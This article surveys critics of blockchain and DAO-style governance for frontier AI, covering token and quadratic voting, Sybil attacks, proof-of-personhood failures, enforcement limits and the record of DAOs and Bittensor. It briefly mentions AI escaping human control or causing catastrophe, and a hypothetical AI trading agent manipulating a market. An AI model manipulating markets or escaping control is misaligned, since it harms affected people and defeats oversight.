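# Skeptics of crypto-style governance for frontier AI

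## The proposals and their critics

Crypto-style governance means running an organization through votes and payments on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner can rewrite it. So far, most organizations run this way have been financial services and online communities. Some people want to use the same method to govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that build them. The dispute is over whether votes and incentives on a blockchain could govern those companies in place of states.

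The skeptics of crypto-style governance for frontier AI are either writers who made their names criticizing cryptocurrency or AI policy researchers who think governments should control the hardware that AI runs on. The writers have published little about governing frontier AI, and the researchers have published little about tokens, so part of the skeptical case extends arguments first made about other subjects.

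### Tokens, contracts and votes

A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain that may carry voting rights. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that moves assets automatically when its conditions are met. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, combines the two, using smart contracts and members' votes to run its funds and rules. Under token voting, each token counts as one vote, so a holder of 1,000 tokens outvotes 999 people who hold one each.

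*Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) describes how a DAO usually makes a decision. A member drafts a proposal, chooses the options and their order, and votes on it like any other token holder. If the vote is on the blockchain, a smart contract can carry out the result without anyone's further consent. But on-chain votes cost transaction fees, and most DAOs now vote on outside platforms such as Snapshot. Trusted members then typically carry out the decision.

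DAOs have run multi-billion-dollar financial systems for about a decade, though an early and famous one, The DAO, collapsed in 2016. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by blockchain researchers, calls their standard voting rule plutocratic. One remedy is quadratic voting, in which a holder's votes grow with the square root of their tokens, so 10,000 tokens give 100 votes. In plural voting, each extra vote also costs more, but voters who act alike are discounted, so agreement between people who usually disagree counts for more than the enthusiasm of one bloc. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) applies the same idea to funding, with an algorithm that favors projects whose donors come from different social groups.

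### Quadratic funding and the fake donor

Quadratic funding is a matching rule that rewards many small donors more than one large donor. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed it for sponsors who want to pay for things of public benefit but don't know which ones to pick. (Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain on which many DAOs run; Glen Weyl is an economist.) A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

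F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots of their gifts add up to 100, and the project receives the square of that sum, $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, and the project receives $100 with no match.

The quadratic rule sets total funding at the square of S, the sum of the square roots of all donations, to prevent free riding. When people fund a park by ordinary donations, each gives only until another dollar to the park brings that donor a dollar of benefit. Because donors ignore the benefit to their neighbors, N similar donors stop giving while one more dollar would still create N dollars of value. Under the quadratic rule, an extra dollar from donor i, who has given cᵢ, raises total funding by S/√cᵢ. Donor i therefore keeps giving until the private benefit of one more dollar of funding falls to √cᵢ/S.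 These fractions add up to 1 across all donors, so giving stops at the efficient point, where one more dollar of funding creates one dollar of benefit for all donors combined.

The proof holds only if donors act independently and ignore the cost of the subsidy. It also requires a system that can tell donors apart, which Buterin and colleagues assume from the start. Without one, a person who opens 100 accounts and gives a project $1 from each also collects $10,000 for it. If the money goes to that person's own bank account, they make a $9,900 profit at the sponsor's expense. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many to gain votes or matching money.

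Buterin and colleagues suggest that a sponsor with limited funds mix the quadratic rule with ordinary unmatched giving, which reduces the gain from fake accounts but does not eliminate it. If the quadratic part has a weight of one tenth, the 100 fake accounts still turn $100 into $1,090. Quadratic voting has the same weakness, since someone who spreads 10,000 tokens over 10,000 accounts gets one vote per token. Splitting a holding gains nothing under plain token voting. The rules meant to curb the power of money therefore depend on verifying that each account belongs to a different person.

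Proof of personhood, a method of showing that an account belongs to one unique human, guards against fake identities but not against real people who are paid for the use of theirs. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows a network called Idena from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Idena verified that its users were human, but hidden pools of them still formed quickly, most under "puppeteers" who at best paid people to prove their uniqueness from time to time. Buterin and colleagues had hoped that cartels would fall apart by themselves because members could gain by cheating. In their example of 100 colluders who each put in $1,000, a member who secretly gives nothing comes out about $800 ahead, but a puppeteer who controls the accounts can remove that temptation.

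### What the proponents want for AI

The most concrete proposals concern networks that already have tokens. According to Allen and colleagues, Bittensor, which spreads AI training over many participants' machines, uses token voting to govern its subnetworks and distribute rewards. They add that Modulus Labs and Giza are exploring DAOs for networks that verify AI outputs, but with votes on technical settings, not on the models. *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) argues more broadly that decentralized training, in which independent parties train one model together over the internet, would lower the risk from frontier models, partly through the new forms of governance that come with it.

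In *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, Chaffer (2025) proposes that AI agents, programs that act on their own for a user, lock up tokens as collateral before taking on risky work. A trading agent that manipulated a market would automatically forfeit part of its collateral, and repeat offenders would go on a temporary blacklist. DAOs made up of humans and well-performing AI agents would audit the system, and a panel of humans would review contested penalties. Chaffer calls the scheme purely theoretical.

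Others want the public to vote on how models behave. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants used several voting methods, including quadratic voting, to decide rules for a language model that analyzes political videos. Average satisfaction ranged from 3.89 to 4.17 out of 5, and was higher for a quadratic vote that split voting power 20/80 than for one that split it equally or for any other method. The ratings suggest that people don't mind voting this way, but they don't measure whether a developer would obey the result. Allen and colleagues point out that DAO voting rules in general don't need a blockchain, so a skeptic can accept the rules and still reject the tokens. They also describe a project involving Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in which members of the public suggested and voted on principles for training a model.

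A vote of all humanity would need a register of every person. The white paper of Worldcoin, the eye-scanning identity project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, lists "the democratic governance of AI" among the uses for such a register. WorldDAO's *Proof of Personhood (PoP)* reproduces the chapter that includes this passage.

Distrust of the alternatives underlies these proposals. Allen and colleagues describe crypto as partly a cultural movement, whose values include avoiding reliance on trusted third parties. Some evidence supports this distrust in the case of AI. Several AI companies adopted corporate structures meant to protect the public, but the survey finds that these gave way under pressure from large stakeholders who control money or computing power. Buterin and colleagues criticize states more mildly, objecting that one-person-one-vote systems follow the majority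 even when a minority has more at stake, and tend to underfund small groups. A ledger that no company or government owns appeals to people who hold both views.

According to the survey, people have explored community governance of AI's values, but nobody has put it into practice. Allen and colleagues see no strong incentive for AI companies to give up control of their models. Their judgment deserves some weight because they research blockchains and would like the tools to be useful.

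### The crypto critics

Molly White is a software engineer who writes the newsletter Citation Needed and runs Web3 is Going Just Great, a running catalog of failures and frauds in Web3, the proposed rebuilding of online services on blockchains and tradable tokens. Another of White's sites, Follow the Crypto, tracks the industry's spending on US elections. White is skeptical of token communities and has helped govern a very large community without tokens, having edited Wikipedia for more than fifteen years and served three terms on its Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes among editors.

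In a November 2022 talk, *Is web3 bullshit?*, White said that web3's goals of democratization and decentralization sounded much like her own hopes for the web. But she objected that the projects she looked at mostly moved in the opposite direction, and that their main successes were in marketing, outright scams and "regulatory arbitrage", meaning profiting from regulators' slowness to act on unregistered securities.

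Stephen Diehl, also a software engineer, runs the UK-based Center for Emerging Technology Policy, according to the crypto news outlet Blockworks. His *Web3 is Bullshit* is harsher and more technical than White's criticism. Because every computer in a blockchain network must repeat every program, computation there costs far more than on ordinary servers, and Diehl argues that such networks can grow only by becoming as centralized as the systems they were meant to replace. White was one of 26 technologists who signed an open letter urging US lawmakers to be skeptical of the crypto industry's claims, and Diehl helped promote it.

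David Gerard has written two books on cryptocurrency, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* and *Libra Shrugged*, and writes a long-running blog, often with the journalist Amy Castor. In *Crypto collapse?* (3 June 2023), Castor and Gerard called AI "the same grift" as crypto, frequently with the same grifters. Part of their evidence was that crypto investors had moved into AI. Sequoia Capital, which had published a glowing profile of the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX, had committed heavily to AI, and the crypto fund Paradigm had expanded its focus to include it. These moves don't show that the product was empty, and Castor and Gerard conceded that the technology "is interesting and does things".

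They described ChatGPT as a hugely scaled-up autocomplete and said that an AI takeover was "not impossible" but that the technology of the time was nowhere near it. AI has since become far more capable than this description suggests, so the essay is no longer a reliable guide to what AI can do. But their suspicions about who gains from the hype, and about employers using AI to worsen pay and conditions, don't depend on the systems being weak.

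### Two camps that disagree about the danger

Compute governance is the regulation of AI through the chips and data centers needed to train and run it. A government that knows who holds the chips, and can block a sale or limit a training run, can constrain AI developers without relying on their goodwill. Researchers at policy institutes and universities, Lennart Heim and Girish Sastry among the best known, have developed the idea. It appeals to many people because they think advanced AI could escape human control, a concern that Castor and Gerard ridiculed.

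In the wider policy debate, fear of an AI takeover is common among supporters of compute governance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose governance team works on a possible international agreement, said in May that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe" (MIRI 2026). Castor and Gerard had earlier described MIRI as a research institute that does almost no research. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), calls for preventing the development of AI that matches or exceeds people across the board. Some people favor controls on chips for other reasons, such as military competition with China.

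The two sides also disagree about which laws to pass. In 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license large AI providers, which Castor and Gerard took as a request for a "regulatory moat" around OpenAI. They preferred the European Union's planned rules, which they said dealt with what AI companies were actually doing wrong. The same suspicion could apply to a regime that licenses the owners of large data centers, though Castor and Gerard did not make that argument.

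Of the three crypto critics, Diehl has engaged most with AI policy. *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, dated March 2024 in Diehl's own index of posts, complains that opponents of AI rarely say what law they want. Diehl thinks bans on kinds of neural networks would probably fail under the First Amendment, while fines for training on copyrighted work without consent are easier to defend in court. The essay also suggests compulsory disclosure and audits of training data, liability rules for harm caused by autonomous systems, and taxes on automation that displaces workers. These are all government measures, and the essay does not discuss governing AI companies by token. Diehl also doubts that the current type of model will lead to general AI. White approaches the question through identity. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* traces how that project's pitch changed from redistributing wealth, to solving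 crypto's Sybil problem, to telling humans from AI and supporting "global democratic processes".

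## The arguments from legitimacy and enforcement

The skeptics' case depends on who gets a vote, who can make a company obey the result, and whether the industry selling the tokens wants rules at all. None of the crypto critics has made this case step by step for frontier AI.

### Who gets a vote

An institution that sets binding rules should be accountable to the people those rules affect. Frontier AI affects nearly everyone, but a token vote is accountable only to token holders, in proportion to their holdings. It therefore has no standing to set the rules for frontier AI.

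White's doubts about DAOs support part of this argument. In a 2022 interview with Fast Company Middle East, White said that DAOs try to "codify very complex social structures", often on the assumption that members act in good faith and want roughly the same things. White named co-ops, the Wikimedia movement and Alcoholics Anonymous as older examples of decentralized groups, and doubted that anyone with much experience of such groups would think code could fully represent how they work. The point also applies to AI, where a lab's investors, an illustrator whose drawings went into the training data and a hospital that relies on the model want different things, and no voting program can settle in advance how much weight each should get.

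In *Web3 is Bullshit* (2021), Diehl asked who would look after people's private photos on a decentralized social network, remove illegal images and reset forgotten passwords. Diehl's answer was that somebody always holds this kind of power and "it's just a question of who". Likewise, somebody in an AI company decides when to stop a training run and who may copy the model. This argument shows that a blockchain doesn't remove the need to choose someone, but not that token holders are the wrong people to decide.

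The argument's weak point is its opening premise that everyone affected must have a say, because no existing government meets that standard either. A translator in Manila may lose work to a model built in California, but has no vote in California or in US federal elections. Vili Lehdonvirta, an economic sociologist at the University of Oxford and a critic of crypto, accepts a version of this point in a podcast interview, Rational Reminder's *Understanding Crypto 15*. Lehdonvirta says that a world divided into separate territories handles global problems such as climate change badly, and doubts that the nation-state is the final form of human self-government.

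Proponents can also try to separate votes from wealth, which is the aim of plural voting. Raising the price of each extra vote isn't enough, because large holders still get more votes than small ones and people with no tokens get none. Organizers would have to give every person the same number of voting credits and stop people from selling them. That requires a register of unique humans, with the difficulties that Idena ran into.

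Once a community has agreed on who may vote and how to hold administrators to account, it has little need for a blockchain, because it could run the same system on an ordinary server. Lehdonvirta calls this the blockchain paradox, but allows that cryptography might still help where people can't trust the server's administrators. People regularly email Lehdonvirta to say they have solved the paradox, but Lehdonvirta thinks no one has succeeded so far.

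Another reply is that unhappy members can leave. Blockchain software is usually open source, so dissenters can "fork" it, meaning copy it and continue under different rules. Lehdonvirta objects that a person who forks alone has nobody to trade with, so leaving requires the same collective decision-making that the fork was supposed to replace. Forking would help even less with AI, because people who copied a DAO that governs an AI company would get the voting software and the records but not the company.

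The legitimacy argument is therefore strong against token voting but much weaker against a plural vote that gives each person equal credits. A worldwide vote of that kind could include people who are left out by every state with a frontier lab. Its organizers would still need a way to make the labs comply.

### Who can make a lab comply

A rule binds an unwilling company only if someone can detect a breach, the penalty outweighs the gain from it, and someone can impose that penalty without the company's agreement. A smart contract can seize only assets already under its control, which don't include a lab's chips, staff or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). It therefore can't hold an unwilling lab to a rule.

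Detection is a problem too, because a smart contract responds only to what someone records on the blockchain. If a DAO voted to limit the size of training runs, somebody would have to inspect the data centers and report what they found. If it voted for a pause, engineers would have to stop the machines. Lehdonvirta told Rational Reminder that blockchain developers repeatedly tell token holders they can't or won't carry out a proposal that has passed, and that no code can compel them to. White described project leaders who did something other than what their community had voted for.

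Lehdonvirta argues that blockchains can administer rules without settling who makes them, and traces this problem to the design of Bitcoin, the first major cryptocurrency. In ancient Athens, citizens put personal tokens into slots in a stone slab, the kleroterion, and black and white balls determined at random who would hold office that day. Bitcoin uses a kind of lottery to choose who records roughly the last ten minutes of transactions. Both methods spread administrative power so thinly that no one official can do much harm. But the Athenians also had assemblies for making laws, and Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, built nothing comparable.

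Nakamoto capped each block of Bitcoin transactions at one megabyte, apparently as a stopgap against spam, which limited the network to three or four transactions per second. When users later fought over raising the cap, they had no procedure that all sides accepted. Lehdonvirta calls the result "cryptocracy", or hidden rule, because people are still in charge but most users can't tell who they are. Some Bitcoin supporters now prefer to leave the rules alone. That would be a poor policy for frontier AI, where each generation of models can do things that the previous rules weren't written to cover.

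A proponent can reply that a lab might voluntarily put assets under a smart contract. For example, it could post a $1 billion bond and lose the money if an agreed panel reports a breach. This is Chaffer's collateral scheme for AI agents, scaled up to a whole company. It has an advantage over an ordinary fine because the contract can take the money without a lawsuit.

But a bond deters a breach only if its size, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the gain. With a 50% chance of detection, a $1 billion bond deters breaches worth less than $500 million. A lab that expected a forbidden training run to earn it several billion dollars would treat the bond as a fee. The lab also has to agree to post the bond, and to its size and the panel, and the most reckless lab is the least likely to agree. A law could require every lab to post one, but then the state would be compelling the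 labs and the smart contract would only hold the money, which a bank can also do.

Board rights would give a DAO more control. If a lab let a DAO appoint a majority of its directors, those directors could replace the chief executive and so control the staff, chips and weights. But the lab would have to grant this right, which would exist only under company law. If managers refused to seat the DAO's directors, the DAO would have to sue, and courts don't always treat a DAO as its members expect. This fits Lehdonvirta's general point that people keep most promises without going to court, but states ultimately enforce contracts and property rights. Even the name "Ethereum" depends on state enforcement. When that network split, the version backed by the Ethereum Foundation, which owns the trademark, kept the name.

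Labs policing each other without courts could shun any lab that broke its word, but this would hurt a lab less than it hurt traders in the online marketplaces of the 1980s. Lehdonvirta describes how those traders kept their word because the community shunned anyone who didn't, a system that broke down when millions of strangers arrived in the 1990s. Frontier labs are few enough to resemble the earlier, smaller community, but rival labs mostly don't need each other's future business the way the traders did.

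Bonds and board seats could still help a lab that wants to constrain itself. The enforcement argument holds against the stronger claim that they could replace a state's power over an unwilling lab.

### The charge of evasion

Diehl argues that Web3 exists to sell investments without obeying securities law, which generally requires sellers to register their offerings and disclose what buyers are getting. This claim can be extended into an argument against letting Web3 govern frontier AI, since an industry built to escape rules is a bad choice to impose them on others.

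Diehl has made versions of the charge for years. The 2021 essay called web3 a way to continue "the gravy train of evading securities regulation". In *The Case Against Crypto in 2025*, Diehl drew on experience leading engineering teams that had tried to make blockchains work for regulated finance. Diehl argued that the features that set blockchains apart, such as records that nobody can alter and networks that anyone can join, made them unsuitable for that work, and that without those features they were just inefficient databases. Diehl predicted that strict enforcement of the US securities acts of 1933 and 1934 would effectively end the industry's American operations.

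A year later, in *Crypto in 2026*, Diehl accused the largest exchanges of incorporating offshore and settling through chains of shell companies so that US legal orders never reach them. By then the charge was as much about political influence as about evasion, since the industry has less need to evade laws to the extent that it can get them written to suit it. The essay describes American law shifting in the industry's favor through the GENIUS Act of 2025, which created a separate and, in Diehl's view, weaker federal license for companies that issue stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar.

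Diehl's account calls for some caution because the 2025 essay advises congressional staff on how to defeat the industry and recommends political messaging that "doesn't need to be strictly factual". But Diehl's opponents concede much of the charge.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is one of those opponents. *Regulate Web3 Apps, Not Protocols*, from its crypto arm, a16z crypto, compares blockchain software to the shared protocols that carry email and web pages. Governments left those protocols alone and regulated the businesses that used them. a16z crypto wants the same for web3, with legal duties for companies that offer apps and none for the decentralized software underneath.

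a16z crypto's *Regulate Web3 Apps, Not Protocols Part III* admits that the comparison has limits. Nobody collects a fee when an email goes out, but a DAO can earn money from its software. Suppose a DAO runs an exchange whose official website refuses to list tokenized securities, as the law requires. Anyone can build another website that trades them through the same smart contracts, and the DAO earns a commission on each trade. It then has a reason to fund and advertise the illegal sites. The article proposes that DAOs take no fees from apps that break the law and do nothing to promote them. If such rules worked, evasion would be a problem of incentives that regulators could fix, and not the fixed purpose that Diehl describes.

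The same article says that autonomous software can't judge whether an asset is a security without human intermediaries. Judging whether an AI model is dangerous is surely no easier. The article also argues that governance tokens need to have value, because otherwise an attacker could buy control cheaply. If a DAO governed an AI lab and its tokens paid a share of the lab's revenue, holders would lose money by voting to delay a model. If the tokens paid nothing, the lab itself might be able to buy up the votes for very little.

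The firm has a large financial interest in the outcome. Its crypto arm has raised nearly $10 billion across five funds, according to The Information's *Andreessen Horowitz to Drop 'Crypto' From Name of Flagship Blockchain Fund*. (The arm became a16z Frontier in October 2026, a name unrelated to "frontier AI".) In a notice attached to its posts, the firm says it is "acting in its own financial interest" when it invests in tokens. This interest is a reason to give the firm's concessions more weight than its conclusions, though it doesn't refute the email comparison.

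The firm has applied the argument to AI. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that the law should punish people who commit fraud or other crimes with AI but not regulate how models are built, just as it punishes an attack with a hammer without dictating how to make hammers. Perault also points out that start-ups can't afford the dozens of lawyers that large companies can assign to compliance. But supporters of compute governance worry that an AI system, unlike a hammer still in the factory, could cause harm during training or testing. They also worry about harm after someone steals a system. In either case, punishing a user would come too late.

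Diehl and a16z are closer on sanctions than their tone suggests. After a US appeals court held that unalterable smart-contract code was not property that the Treasury could block, Diehl accepted that sanctions must target companies and conduct, not code. They still disagree about how many of those companies should survive. The evasion charge applies only to tradable tokens, since a nonprofit that ran a plural vote with credits nobody could sell would have no investment to hide from regulators.

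### When companies capture the state

All of this leaves the job to governments, and the strongest reply is that companies can capture governments too. White, who has collected much of the evidence for this, expanded Follow the Crypto to cover AI in 2026 and renamed it Tech Influence Watch. In *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, White counted more than $400 million in political contributions from crypto and AI companies and their executives in a single election cycle. The running total on *Tech Influence Watch* later reached $526.6 million.

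Andreessen Horowitz was the largest contributor at launch, with $93.5 million. It funds both Fairshake, crypto's main network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections), and Leading the Future, an AI network that OpenAI also backs. Josh Vlasto, a longtime adviser to Fairshake, heads Leading the Future, and the OpenAI executive Chris Lehane helped set up both networks. White reports that after the crypto industry spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, regulators dropped or paused at least 21 crypto investigations and enforcement cases. Diehl describes a loop in which customers' losses fund campaign contributions, which secure lax rules that allow more losses.

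AI companies don't all want the same rules. In a New York congressional primary, Leading the Future spent $6.3 million against Alex Bores, who favors tech regulation, while a group backed by Anthropic spent about $3.5 million to support him. Bores lost by a few thousand votes, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). White sees both camps as companies trying to write their own rules.

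None of this shows that a token vote would be harder to capture. Someone who buys governance tokens gets votes directly, while someone who spends on a campaign has to persuade voters, who can take the spending as a reason to vote the other way. In Ohio, crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, from returning to the Senate in 2026, but he won.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White reads the November results as a voter backlash against tech money. The results support that reading less strongly than White suggests, because Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, describes a sweeping Democratic victory, and Fairshake had backed Republicans in all three competitive general-election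 races it lost. Crypto money did better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of $48.5 million went to the winning side.

White concludes that the spending depends on voters not knowing about it, and so publishes the figures in close to real time, while people can still act on them. The ads rarely mention crypto or AI. Those that helped defeat Brown in 2024 were about manufacturing jobs and immigration. In a poll that White cites, 73% of voters disapproved of officials having business ties to crypto, but 55% didn't know that the president had any. Two Illinois candidates who told voters about the crypto money spent against them won their primaries anyway.

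White's essay doesn't consider replacing the state, and its argument gives little reason to do so. Voters can already remove the legislators whom the industry supports. A new institution would have to build that power from nothing, and the same donors could buy into the institution. But White's remedy works only for people who can vote in American elections, which excludes most of the people frontier AI affects.

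## How token-governed organizations have worked in practice

DAOs have a ten-year record, much of it public because blockchains openly record payments and many votes. Most DAOs manage money and none has governed a frontier AI lab, so their record is only an analogy for the AI proposals. It is most useful for studying problems that any token-governed body would face, such as members who don't vote and emergencies that the code wasn't written to handle.

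### The DAO

The DAO was meant to be a venture capital fund without managers. Developers at Slock.it, a German start-up, wrote a smart contract that would collect ether, Ethereum's currency, and pay it out to projects that the contributors voted to fund. According to Gerard's *The DAO*, it opened on 30 April 2016 and took in more than $150 million from 11,000 investors, 14% of all ether then in existence.

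Researchers had already called for a moratorium on The DAO because parts of its design would almost certainly lose investors money. On 9 June a programmer described a flaw that affected several smart contracts, including The DAO's. A program could collect the same money repeatedly by requesting another withdrawal before the contract updated the balance. Slock.it's Stephen Tual announced on 12 June that no funds were at risk. Five days later an attacker used the flaw to drain $50 million. Investors couldn't stop it, because changing the contract required two weeks of consensus among the participants.

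On 20 July an outside body, the Ethereum Foundation, rescued The DAO by changing Ethereum's software to reverse the theft. Several of the foundation's leading figures were curators of The DAO, had invested heavily in it, or both. Gerard concludes that code is law "until the whales are in danger of losing money" (whales are very large holders).

That criticism is a little harsh, because the reversal also helped small investors, and a court would probably have tried to return the money too. The foundation could not force anyone to go along. People who objected kept running the old software, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic. But nobody had agreed beforehand who could order a reversal, on what grounds, or whether people with money at stake should take part. The decision fell to those who could rewrite the underlying software and persuade others to run it.

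In an AI company, the equivalent people are the ones with access to the model weights and the data centers. Their emergencies could also be harder to undo, because nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied it, whereas Ethereum's developers could restore an old ledger.

### Who votes

*Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) collects the main measurements of how later DAOs have voted. Cong and colleagues analyzed 342 DAOs and found that voters who each cast more than 5% of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power in decisions. Turnout averaged about 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in traditional corporations. Other researchers found that turnout had fallen over time, to 1–2% in the latest votes they examined.

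A study of 872 DAOs is somewhat more favorable to defenders. It found that insiders such as project owners, administrators and developers held enough votes on average to decide matters alone in 7.54% of the organizations, or about 66. In the other 92%, insiders needed support from other voters, though with turnout this low they may not have needed much.

Large holders dominate shareholder votes too, so concentration alone doesn't make a DAO worse than a company. A bigger difference is that control of a DAO can change hands quickly and quietly. An investor who buys more than 5% of a listed American company has to disclose it, while a buyer can accumulate a DAO's tokens in anonymous wallets. In mid-2024 a trader known as Humpy gathered tokens of Compound, a crypto lending service, in several wallets and passed a proposal to move part of its funds into a vault that Humpy controlled. *The fallacy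 of decentralised autonomous organisations* (Jirásek, 2023) describes a cruder case at BuildFinance, where a user acquired a majority of the votes and emptied the treasury.

Low turnout makes such raids cheaper. According to Balietti and colleagues, voters at Compound and the exchange Uniswap use less than 10% of the tokens on average. A buyer with slightly more than 10% could therefore outvote everyone who normally takes part, unless the raid alarmed other holders into voting. If a DAO controlled an AI company, a buyer could gain control of its models this way for much less than a majority of the tokens would cost.

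Sometimes the large holder is an ordinary investor. In early 2023 Andreessen Horowitz opposed a Uniswap proposal about which technical partner to use on another blockchain. The firm had lent most of its voting rights to others, and Jirásek writes that it could have defeated the proposal alone if it had kept them. People who hold the keys to a DAO's assets can also act without any vote. Investors in AnubisDAO lost $60 million in what Jirásek classes as a "rug pull", in which founders drain the treasury.

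DAOs have done better when they had one simple goal. ConstitutionDAO raised more than $40 million within days to bid for a rare copy of the US Constitution, lost the auction, and offered contributors refunds. UkraineDAO raised millions for Ukraine during the war with Russia. Balietti and colleagues count both as successes.

Their contributors had to agree on only one thing, but the people governing an AI lab would have to keep making contested decisions for years.

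By 2026, some crypto investors had become critical of token governance. Ali Yahya, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, wrote that the industry had spent ten years "rediscovering the hard way that direct democracy is a bad idea". Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, reports the debate that followed. Jake Brukhman, who runs the crypto investment firm CoinFund, replied that governance had turned out to happen almost everywhere except on the blockchain. Yahya still thinks new founders can reinvent DAOs. Simon Hudson, whose DAO manages an "autonomous AI artist" that has earned millions from its art, agrees but concedes that many people have had bad experiences with DAOs.

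Yahya's diagnosis is consistent with a turnout of 6%. If a DAO asks every member to study every proposal, most members stop voting and the largest holders decide. This differs from the usual complaint about direct democracy, which is that the crowd has too much power.

Weiss also describes a use of token voting that is closer to policing an AI lab. When users of the prediction market Polymarket disagree about whether an event has happened, token holders on a separate network vote on the answer, and a small group of large holders, known as whales, often decides the result. A DAO ruling on whether a lab had broken a safety promise would face the same problem, with far more money at stake.

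### One person, one vote

Idena, a proof-of-personhood network, is the best-documented attempt to limit the power of large token holders by giving each person one vote, but its users rented out their identities. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that by May 2022, 23 entities, less than 0.6% of the separate entities on the network, controlled at least about 40% of its accounts and the distribution of about 48% of its rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts.

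This result came from payments of only $2 to $14 every few weeks, which users could earn for proving that they were human. Votes over a frontier lab would be worth buying even if the network removed this incentive by paying no rewards, and AI companies could offer much more than $14. The finding is hard to dismiss as hostility to crypto, because Ohlhaver had co-written a paper with Buterin and Weyl in favor of blockchain-based identity.

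Worldcoin, since renamed World, tries to ensure that each person signs up only once by using a device called the Orb, which scans a person's irises and compares them with earlier scans. White's 2023 critique in Citation Needed starts with who controls the device. If one company makes every Orb, that company alone can build in a backdoor and register people who don't exist. If other companies can make Orbs, someone has to audit each one, because a doctored Orb could produce fake identities and collect tokens for them. White doubted that audits could keep up with billions of sign-ups.

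The project had also reserved 25% of its tokens for insiders, up from an initial 20%. That would give them a financial stake in how the register was run, though no extra votes in a system with one vote per person. The resale of identities is a more direct threat. White reported a black market in which people in Cambodia, Nigeria and elsewhere scanned their eyes for a fee and handed the accounts to buyers, many of them in China. At the time, Worldcoin had no ongoing check that an account still belonged to the person who had opened it, and sellers had no way to get their accounts back. As with Idena, the scan could confirm that a human had signed up, but not who was using the account.

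Buterin was more favorable in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, an essay published in July 2023, the month the token launched. He shared several of White's concerns, including that the code derived from an iris might reveal someone's sex, ethnicity or medical conditions. But he thought that without any proof of personhood, online life would probably depend more on centralized identity systems, money and closed communities. He recommended combining iris scanners with other methods, such as having people vouch for each other, so that no single method had to be trustworthy.

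White would presumably answer that many governments already run identity systems, some of them biometric. That only partly solves the problem for a vote on AI, because a government that wanted to influence the vote could issue false identities too, and a worldwide register would have to rely on every government.

### Who controls Bittensor

Several blockchain projects already sell AI services and promise their users a say. Mafrur (2025) reviews ten of them in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* and warns of an "illusion of decentralized AI", in which a project hands out tokens and spreads its computers around the world while a small group keeps control of training, data and software updates. Nearly all ten did most of their AI work on computers outside the blockchain, where users had to trust the operators. Fetch.ai's foundation still had significant influence over governance. Numerai, a hedge fund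 that buys predictions from outsiders, centrally chose among the outsiders' models.

Bittensor is a good test because it is large and its token is valuable. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) puts its market value in March 2026 at $3.4 billion, with 128 active subnets, each devoted to a task such as generating text or predicting protein structures. Participants called miners do the work, and others called validators score it. Of a subnet's newly issued tokens, 41% go to miners, 41% to validators, and 18% to the subnet's owner.

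In Bittensor, a validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the tokens locked up behind it. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) measured stakes across all 64 subnets active between March 2023 and February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

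The 90% figure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes miners, who don't do the scoring. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%. Larger and older subnets were also less concentrated. But one person can own many wallets, so the true concentration may be higher. Lui and Sun found that miners' rewards correlated much more strongly with their stake (0.50 to 0.80) than with the trust scores validators gave them (0.10 to 0.30). Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralized-AI company, and their data end the day before an upgrade that changed how Bittensor divides tokens among subnets.

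Stake in Bittensor gives someone influence over rewards, but not the power to change the network's software. By mid-2026, upgrades were controlled by the Triumvirate, a group of three keys held by the Opentensor Foundation. Developers had removed an earlier voting body, and *Governance*, in the project's documentation, states, "There is no on-chain voting today." Mafrur's description of Bittensor as relying on DAO-style voting for oversight was therefore out of date.

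In April 2026, Covenant AI, which had used Bittensor to train a large language model across many independent machines, announced that it was leaving over this arrangement. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the three-key system "decentralization theatre" and said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled it. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare also accused Steeves of cutting off token payments to Covenant's subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own channels, and selling tokens to pressure the company. The price of Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours.

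Steeves denied most of this the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves denies being able to suspend payments and says the token sales came to less than 1% of Steeves's investment in Dare's teams.

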